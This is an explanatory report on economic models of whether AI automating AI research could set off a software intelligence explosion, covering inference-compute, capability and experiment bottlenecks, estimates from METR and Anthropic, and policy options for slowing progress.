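An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference loop can matter. In it, past discoveries have an elasticity of 0.3 for each kind of algorithm, both kinds respond to capability with an elasticity of 0.8 and to effective inference compute with an elasticity of 0.4, and ε(C, A) is 0.5. The core loop comes to 0.57 and would fizzle on its own, but the inference loop adds 0.76, bringing the total to 1.33. If training research responded to effective inference compute with an elasticity of only 0.1, the inference loop would add 0.19 and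 the total would be 0.76.

Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. They cite an experiment at METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell off much less, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and their costs include the chips for trial runs as well as inference.

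The result is consistent with capability and inference compute being complements, but with capability as the scarce input. The experiment increased spending on agents of a given ability. Finding an inference bottleneck would require holding the budget fixed and measuring how much less each further improvement in the model adds.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strongly research must respond to capability for the core loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They define C as e^ECI, so ε(R, C) is approximately the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the index.

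| Quantity | Value used | How they obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency | Threefold a year | A 2024 estimate for the pretraining of language models |
| Growth in research effort | Threefold a year | Growth in staff at AI companies and in the stock of AI chips |
| Return to research | 1 | ln 3 / ln 3 |
| ε(C, A) | 6.5 | Slope of ECI against the logarithm of training compute |
| Threshold for ε(R, C) | 0.15 | 1 / (1 × 6.5) |

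The value of 6.5 means that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. To apply this to algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in training efficiency raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

To meet the threshold, each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

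To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would require a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

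Most of the problems with the 9% figure suggest that it is too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and human labour is only part of research effort. ε(R, C) should measure the effect of better models with inference compute held fixed, but Anthropic's staff also ran their better models far more, so some of their gain should be attributed to K. The calculation also pairs a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

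Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, also estimates the productivity gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of 4.4% per point.

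The 9% could nonetheless be too low for today's models, because it is an average since February 2025 and Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising. Later evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports from the assessment that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

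If those two models were less than about 4.5 index points apart, a true doubling of research effort between them would exceed the 15% threshold. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He argues that when researchers become more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that this compute accounts for some of the faster progress. His argument is about compute for experiments, but the effect of inference compute is similarly hard to separate from the effect of better models whenever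 a company adds chips and improves its models at the same time.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training. Using that instead of the threefold figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Two other corrections would raise the threshold. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since coding agents became common, which would lower the return to research. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, so with fixed training compute, better algorithms might add less capability than the value of 6.5 implies.

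In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Taken at face value, it implies that progress would sustain itself only if the response to capability were about 1.8 times as strong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

### What the formula implies about spending

The 9% comes from a survey. The working formula gives a lower number. Measuring capability on the same scale, Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson. For γ · S_K to reach 15%, inference would have to take 50% of R&D spending if γ is 0.3, or all of it if γ is 0.15, leaving nothing for people or experiments.

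Even a response of 9% would require a share of 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the share, but think it is probably still low compared with spending on researchers and experiments. If the share were 10%, the formula would give a response of 1.5% to 3% per point, a sixth to a third of the survey estimate.

Part of the gap may come from the survey, which probably overstates the gain and includes the effect of running more AI. But the estimate of γ may also be too low for current systems. It combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and both predate today's coding agents. At γ = 0.6, for example, a spending share of 25% would reach the threshold.

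The required share also depends on the threshold, and would be between about 23% and 47% if the threshold were 7% instead of 15%. The calculation leaves out the extra chips that a company can buy when better models bring in more revenue. It also treats γ as a constant, so it does not capture the bottleneck. If capability and inference compute are strong complements, the spending share needed for acceleration rises as capability grows faster than inference compute.

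## The view that capability and inference efficiency must both improve

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that scarce inference compute may weaken capability gains, but the formula behind their estimates omits this effect. In Tadepalli's model, the effect arises because a more capable AI can do more kinds of research tasks, and the same chips must then cover all of them. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion requires capability and inference efficiency each to improve fast enough, and that faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

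### Research as a set of tasks

AI research involves tasks such as writing training code, diagnosing failed runs and choosing the next experiment. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and only people can do the remaining 1−α. (Forethought instead uses α for the weight of labour relative to experiments.) The company has L human researchers and a fixed stock of inference compute, K. Tadepalli measures effective inference compute, X, in researcher-equivalents. If L is 1 and X is 10, the chips supply ten times as much labour as the human staff, but only on the tasks that AI can do.

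On an automated task, human labour and AI labour are interchangeable. Different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1, so well-written code only partly makes up for a badly chosen experiment.

The company assigns its labour so as to get the most research out of it. While AI labour is plentiful, all the people work on tasks that AI cannot do. Each automated task then receives X/α units of labour and each human-only task receives L/(1−α). With these amounts in the CES function from the first section, and each group weighted by its share of the tasks, research capacity is

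R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The formula applies until α reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point, AI labour is spread over so many tasks that each automated task would receive less labour than each human-only one. Some people then return to automated tasks until every task receives the same amount of labour, and capacity is R = L + X.

### Two ceilings on research capacity

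Human-only tasks set one ceiling. However large X becomes, capacity cannot exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Capacity also cannot exceed total labour, L + X, because complementary tasks produce the most when they all receive equal labour, and capacity then equals the total.

The table shows research capacity with L = 1 and σ = 0.61, the value that Tadepalli takes from *GATE*.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | Ceiling from human-only tasks |
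|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 0.99 | 11.0 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |
| Ceiling from total labour | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | |

The top row shows why improving efficiency alone is not enough. When AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises capacity only from 4.3 to 5.5. All the people are already working on the other half, where each task gets 2 units of labour no matter how much AI labour is added. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that do not improve increasingly limit total capacity.

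The column for X = 10 shows why improving capability alone is not enough. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lets the company concentrate its people on a tenth of the tasks, so each human-only task gets 10 units of labour instead of 2. The same AI labour is spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets 11.1 units instead of 20. Overall, capacity rises from 4.3 to 11.0. But labour is then almost evenly distributed, and better models have not added any AI labour, so automating nearly all of the remaining tenth raises capacity by less than 0.1%.

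If the number of chips is fixed, improving capability therefore adds less to research capacity as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. At X = 10, shrinking the human-only share by 1% raises capacity by 1.6% when AI can do half the tasks, but by 0.02% when it can do nine tenths. Doubling inference compute, by contrast, raises capacity by 11% in the first case and by 83% in the second. Slow growth in inference compute would thus limit research capacity only a little while people still do much of the research, but a great deal once AI can do most of it.

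### Many weak researchers and one outstanding one

Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency to answer the first section's Alec Radford example, in which enough first-year students together outdo one outstanding researcher. In his model, capacity stays below 5.9 even with a million copies of an AI that can do only half the tasks. Similarly, if none of the students can tell a promising research direction from a poor one, the company can't get that task done by hiring more of them.

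Tadepalli solves the problem only between tasks. Within an automated task, he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so doing the task superbly is equivalent to doing it adequately with less compute. He acknowledges that his own criticism applies here, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It is still much harder to accept for choosing what to investigate than for cleaning data.

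Experiments with teams of AI agents offer some early evidence on the returns to adding agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed. On harder problems, he finds that the clearest results from larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse. Under logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. He says that Alan Chan and colleagues assume much higher returns in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In Tadepalli's equations, doubling research labour at most doubles the pace.

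OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, is an apparent counterexample. OpenAI announced a solution after about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once in an 88-hour run. However, nobody has reported what 100 of the same agents would have achieved, so it is hard to tell how much the other 9,900 contributed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes such teams as a new way to turn compute into better performance, at least up to a point, now that OpenAI sometimes trains models alongside other agents. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a related argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that current systems excel at, because persistence uncovers many easy gains in both.

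Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests reconciling these findings by treating useful research input as limited by whichever is scarcer, raw labour or the means of dividing up and coordinating its work. Human research teams grew slowly enough for coordination to keep up, but an AI workforce might grow too fast. Tadepalli's model can only represent this difficulty through λ, the exponent for duplicated work, and his estimates reuse the value of λ for human researchers.

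### The two conditions

To find out whether progress accelerates, Tadepalli makes capability and inference efficiency both depend on A, which in this section is the level of AI technology in general, not only training efficiency. When A rises by 1%, inference efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%. A grows according to Forethought's form of the Jones equation, with A in place of software S.

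With a fixed human staff and fixed chips, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η, and the ceiling from human-only tasks grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research capacity follows whichever of them grows more slowly. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if R^λ outgrows A^β. Since that has to hold for the slower of the two, there are two conditions:

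- efficiency: λη / β > 1
- capability: λμ / [(1−σ)β] > 1

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. The efficiency returns are the parameter r from the Forethought work, applied to the cost of running models, and the capability returns are the same measure applied to the ceiling set by human-only tasks.

The term 1−σ makes the capability condition easier to meet when tasks can partly replace one another. Halving the human-only share multiplies the ceiling by 5.9 when σ is 0.61, whereas it would only double the ceiling if σ were 0.

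AI never does all of the research in this model, because the share that only humans can do keeps shrinking without reaching zero. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude from indirect evidence that tasks which resist automation need not prevent an explosion. The model's test is easier to apply than Eth and Davidson's, which begins only once AI can do everything, because people can try to measure the speed of automation today.

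When both conditions hold, A also goes to infinity at a finite date in the equations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this kind of result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because each new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. If there is a minimum time for each round, progress can still speed up, but it can't become infinite by any particular date. The two conditions are therefore better used to test whether progress will accelerate than to predict a singularity.

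### Using task lengths to measure capability

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has rated its own research in 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes.

He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of work automated by a longer horizon then depends on how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. For long tasks he uses a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, about 60% with his estimate of k = 1.31.

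Tadepalli estimates k from METR's own test suite. The suite has 96 tasks with suitable measured human times, but he fits the distribution only to the 15 that took longer than four hours. When he includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work.

Horizons have also grown partly because companies trained models with more compute, and an explosion on fixed hardware could not rely on that. He attributes 46% of the growth to software. Each rate in the table is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a rate of 0.69 would mean doubling every year.

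| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in inference efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizons | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail of the task-length distribution, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

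When technology and research input both grow at steady rates, the unknown exponents cancel, as they did for Cunningham and colleagues. The efficiency returns are then the growth of inference efficiency divided by the growth of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

For the capability returns, the rate at which software shrinks the human-only share takes the place of efficiency growth, and 1−σ enters the denominator:

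(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45, allowing for rounding in the inputs.

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI labour about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up. It also cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research capacity 11-fold.

The capability figure's apparently comfortable margin depends on a value of σ that nobody has estimated. With σ = 0 and the other central values unchanged, the figure would drop to about 1.35. A bigger concern is that METR's tasks may not resemble research. On METR's 16-factor "messiness" scale, the tasks average 3.2 and none scores above 8, while research often has unclear goals and no automatic check on the answer. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on this kind of task. A system could reach it and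 still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Anthropic's totals allow a rough cross-check. The Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, compared with 1% in March. The rest fell from 99% to 74% in five months, an annual rate of 0.70. With the same share attributed to software and the same σ, the capability returns are

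(0.46 × 0.70) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 0.96.

This is less than a third of Tadepalli's figure and just below the threshold. The comparison probably understates capability, because completing work with so little supervision is a stricter standard than being able to do a task. Automation that follows an S-shaped curve also removes little of the remaining work at first and more later. Still, measuring research work directly gives a much less reassuring result than using time horizons.

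### Results of the simulation

To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli draws all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times and checks the two conditions each time. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns, with a central estimate of 1.07, and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
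| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The median capability returns are 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the central values of k and σ lie towards the upper ends of their ranges.

Tadepalli describes the 49% as the share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion, and different distributions would change it. For example, he draws σ evenly from 0 to 0.83, although no measurement shows that all those values are equally likely. He sets the lower limit on staff growth by simply mirroring the upper limit around the central value. Every draw also assumes that the model is right. The 49% means that the historical data lie close to the threshold and are not enough to determine which side AI research is on.

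Knowing exactly how fast inference efficiency grows would remove 45% of the variance in the simulation's outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws where efficiency grows most slowly, while 85% of draws meet both conditions in the fifth where it grows fastest. Existing estimates of the growth rate differ by a factor of ten or more, and Tadepalli's central value is a weighted average of four of them.

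The efficiency returns are lower than the capability returns in 80% of draws. He considers this finding more robust than the 49%, with good reason, because growth in research staff appears in both denominators and errors in it cannot change which return is lower. But the ranking depends on time horizons being a good measure of research capability. If the 0.96 from Anthropic's ratings replaced the 3.45, capability would be the tighter constraint.

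### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out experimental compute, although Tadepalli calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This also affects the interpretation of the historical data, because if experiments contributed to past progress, research inputs grew faster than staff numbers did. His upper limit for the combined growth rate is 1.15, which gives efficiency returns of 0.80.

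Both returns are also proportional to λ. If AI researchers duplicated one another's work slightly more than human researchers do, lowering λ by 7%, the central estimate of the efficiency returns would fall below one. The agent experiments that Naam describes suggest that a larger drop in λ is possible.

Tadepalli's model does not represent superhuman research judgement separately. It defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so a system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. Ord similarly says that models based on computational efficiency describe a "labour explosion" and do not model the growth of intelligence itself. He sees them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli's model goes further than these by letting AI learn new tasks, but only tasks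 that people can already do.

Full automation is also outside its scope. Setting α to 1 in the capacity formula removes the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks and leaves R = L + X, so the efficiency condition would still apply. But Tadepalli says analysing full automation properly would require a different model. Some forecasters expect full automation within a few years.

The data come from different periods as well. The staff growth data are mostly from late 2022 onwards, while the main estimate of inference efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. The other estimates in his average cover roughly a decade from 2012. The efficiency return of 1.07 is therefore progress in one period divided by research growth in another, and it is so close to one that a modest mismatch could determine whether it is above or below one.

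### Would slowing efficiency gains slow an explosion first?

Tadepalli concludes from the model that a government that wants to slow frontier AI could prioritize slowing efficiency gains, because efficiency is probably the tighter constraint. In the model, holding the efficiency returns at or below one would rule out a software intelligence explosion however fast capability improved. That would mean lowering them by about 6% at his central estimate, or about 60% at the top of the 95% interval.

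This conclusion concerns the long run, and the effect of a slowdown in the near term depends on how much of research AI can already do. The weight on efficiency in the growth of research capacity is 0.19 when α is 0.5 and X is 10, and rises to 0.89 when α is 0.9. With Tadepalli's software-only growth rates, halving the pace of either kind of progress would have these immediate effects:

| Share of tasks AI can do, with X = 10 | Research capacity grows more slowly if efficiency progress halves | Research capacity grows more slowly if capability progress halves |
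|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | by 4% | by 46% |
| 0.9 | by 49% | by 1% |

A government that acted while AI could do half the tasks would at first slow research far more by slowing gains in capability than by slowing gains in efficiency. That period might be short, because if capability and efficiency kept improving at those rates, the weight on efficiency would rise from 0.19 to about 0.67 within a year. The conclusion therefore applies better to a policy meant to last several years than to one meant to slow research immediately.

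Growth in chips is a more serious difficulty. Tadepalli holds inference compute fixed, but a company facing a limit on efficiency could buy more inference compute. At his central values, 6% annual growth in inference compute would make up for all the growth in AI labour that the limit removed. AI research would progress just as fast, although this would not count as a software explosion because it would rely on new hardware. An efficiency limit would therefore have to come with some control over inference compute.

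A regulator would also struggle to define the limit. In this model, better work at the same cost on an already automated task counts as an efficiency gain, so the rule would have to cover lower running costs and also improvements in quality, many of which customers want. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Cheaper inference is one of the main ways it spreads, so a general limit on efficiency would conflict with that aim. Limiting only the efficiency of AI systems that do AI research would conflict with it less, but companies often run the same models for research and for customers.

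Other proposals would limit how fast capabilities grow. InfoCom reports that Chan and colleagues suggest such limits, and Ord mentions a monthly speed limit as one possible restriction. In Tadepalli's model, a limit would prevent an explosion only if it brought the capability returns below one, which would mean cutting them by about 71% from his central estimate. If Anthropic's ratings are a better guide than that estimate, the returns may already be below one.

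## The view that experiments run short before AI researchers do

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so AI research could slow down even if both of his conditions hold. If AI researchers mostly wait for chips to test their ideas, the company already has more researchers than it can use, and slow growth in inference compute does little harm.

How tightly experiments limit progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, growing AI labour makes up for the fixed experimental compute, and algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort,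 and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examine how laboratories changed their mix of people and chips as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that each laboratory picks the cheapest mix of human researchers (H) and experimental compute (E) for the research it wants to do. If w is the wage and p the price of a unit of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies

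ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly a laboratory shifts towards compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The regression estimate is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. In that case, a laboratory can run x · E/T experiments near the frontier, where T is the compute that trains its frontier models and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Compute became much cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as a company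 does when it cannot replace an input that is getting more expensive. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
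| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which makes compute and labour complements in the raw-compute version too. The price of compute matters this much because better algorithms also let a chip run more experiments, so compute may have become cheaper faster than chip rental prices suggest. If it did, the same shift towards compute implies a lower σ.

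One argument for the second version is that adding training compute to the regression lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero, whereas it should not change σ if raw compute were the right measure. But the data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes E/T constant by assumption, so the data can't show how a laboratory behaves when it can run more or fewer near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. With only 27 observations, the study explains what the disagreement depends on better than it estimates σ.

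### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what would slow their research. The interviewer asked them to imagine fast AI copies replacing every employee, giving the 900-fold increase in research labour from which Forethought's simulation starts. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The copies would have their own chips, so the scenario rules out a shortage of inference compute.

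Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The group's estimates of how much faster AI capabilities would advance were far below 900.

| Researcher | Speed-up over the next 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Over 10 years of normal progress | Over 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
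| 2 | 3.3 | | |
| 3 | | | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | |

A fixed ceiling on the usefulness of labour would tend to produce a fast start followed by a slowdown, which only the fourth researcher expected. The first and fifth thought the speed-up would grow over time. The researchers also disagreed about whether AI could get around the constraint by running smaller experiments. The first expected this to save about 5% of the time spent on experiments and the fifth 15% to 20%, while the third expected a tenfold speed-up.

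These answers do not determine σ. Even with σ at 1, Forethought's simulation gives a speed-up of only about 15 from the same workforce. The interviewers also spoke to only five people, all from their own professional contacts, before today's coding agents existed.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The value of small experiments depends on whether an algorithm that helps a small model also helps a large one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI discusses an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of it would come from two changes, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance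 between model size and data.

Gains of this kind create two bottlenecks. Ho stresses the first, which is that a company with a fixed amount of training compute stops gaining the extra efficiency that comes from making models larger. The second is that experimental compute becomes scarcer, because a small test may reject a good idea or approve a bad one. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and has described many ideas that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones. Conversely, training on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but proved important for GPT-4.

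*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at every scale gave a combined benefit equal to 3.5 times more compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no benefit in training at this size. Josephson estimates from published results that the transformer gives large models a benefit equal to 10 to 50 times more compute, and suggests that perhaps 99% of the historical gain came from techniques that need scale. However, the team tested only one size of model, so the evidence that other techniques improve with scale comes from the literature. The 99% estimate also depends mostly on the transformer and its derivatives.

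Neither piece of evidence is strong enough to show that future discoveries will need large tests. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better training data account for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. He points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If AI researchers can keep improving data with small tests, experiments would limit them less.

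Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more statistics on past progress will not resolve this. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each group finds. They would also take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. They acknowledge that the second experiment is difficult because finding out what works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

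### How high the ceiling might be

Epoch AI researchers had earlier drawn on evidence from manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a CES function with ρ = (σ−1)/σ, where a negative ρ means that the inputs are complements. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited AI labour could then speed up research only about sixfold. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is about thirtyfold.

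| Research labour, with fixed compute for experiments | Speed-up at ρ = −0.4 | Speed-up at ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times as much | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Very large numbers of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small runs and optimise all the laboratory's software, and a washing-machine factory has no comparable options. The manufacturing studies also cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In the long run, companies also reorganise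 production around whatever is plentiful, and Davidson thinks AI researchers working at high speed might do this in weeks.

He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that experiments would therefore hold back an acceleration only in its later stages. But at ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour gives only a third of the speed-up it gives at ρ = 0.

The effect on acceleration would come even sooner. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, one percent more labour at first adds 0.5% to research effort, but only 0.2% after the 900-fold increase in the interviews. Forethought's returns parameter r is proportional to this response, so if nothing else in its estimate changed, r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5. Research would run about ten times as fast as before automation and then slow down. A fivefold increase in labour would already lower r to about 1.

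Even without a ceiling, a large weight on experiments can prevent an acceleration. Ho and Whitfill guess from OpenAI's spending that a 1% increase in compute adds about 0.67% to research effort, which leaves labour a weight of about a third. They use the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 to estimate the return to research at 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. If compute is fixed, only labour's share counts, and the return falls to about 0.3. Greenblatt gave labour a weight of 0.6, which is one reason his result was much higher.

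Davidson's most important reply is that laboratories need experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both of these inputs to the CES function doubles research effort, so effort grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, and Whitfill and Wu's condition returns to φ + λ > 1. On this account, complementarity would not stop an acceleration.

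The reply fails if useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. Better algorithms make both trial runs and frontier models more powerful, so the two effects cancel in the ratio of E to T. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson suspects that this overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. Leading laboratories now run tests on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal an algorithm that needs scale. If he is right, tests can shrink relative to frontier models without slowing progress, as long as they keep growing in absolute size. With a fixed stock of chips, they could not keep growing for long.

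Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance, which is within Davidson's range even though the two have opposite emphases.

### A company with fewer people and less time

Greenblatt considers the effect of making labour scarcer instead of more plentiful. He imagines an ordinary AI company and a slower one with the same total compute. The slower company has a fifth of the staff, nobody better than today's median researcher, and a fiftieth of the time, or about a week for a year's research. He guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its time to match everything the slower one achieved.

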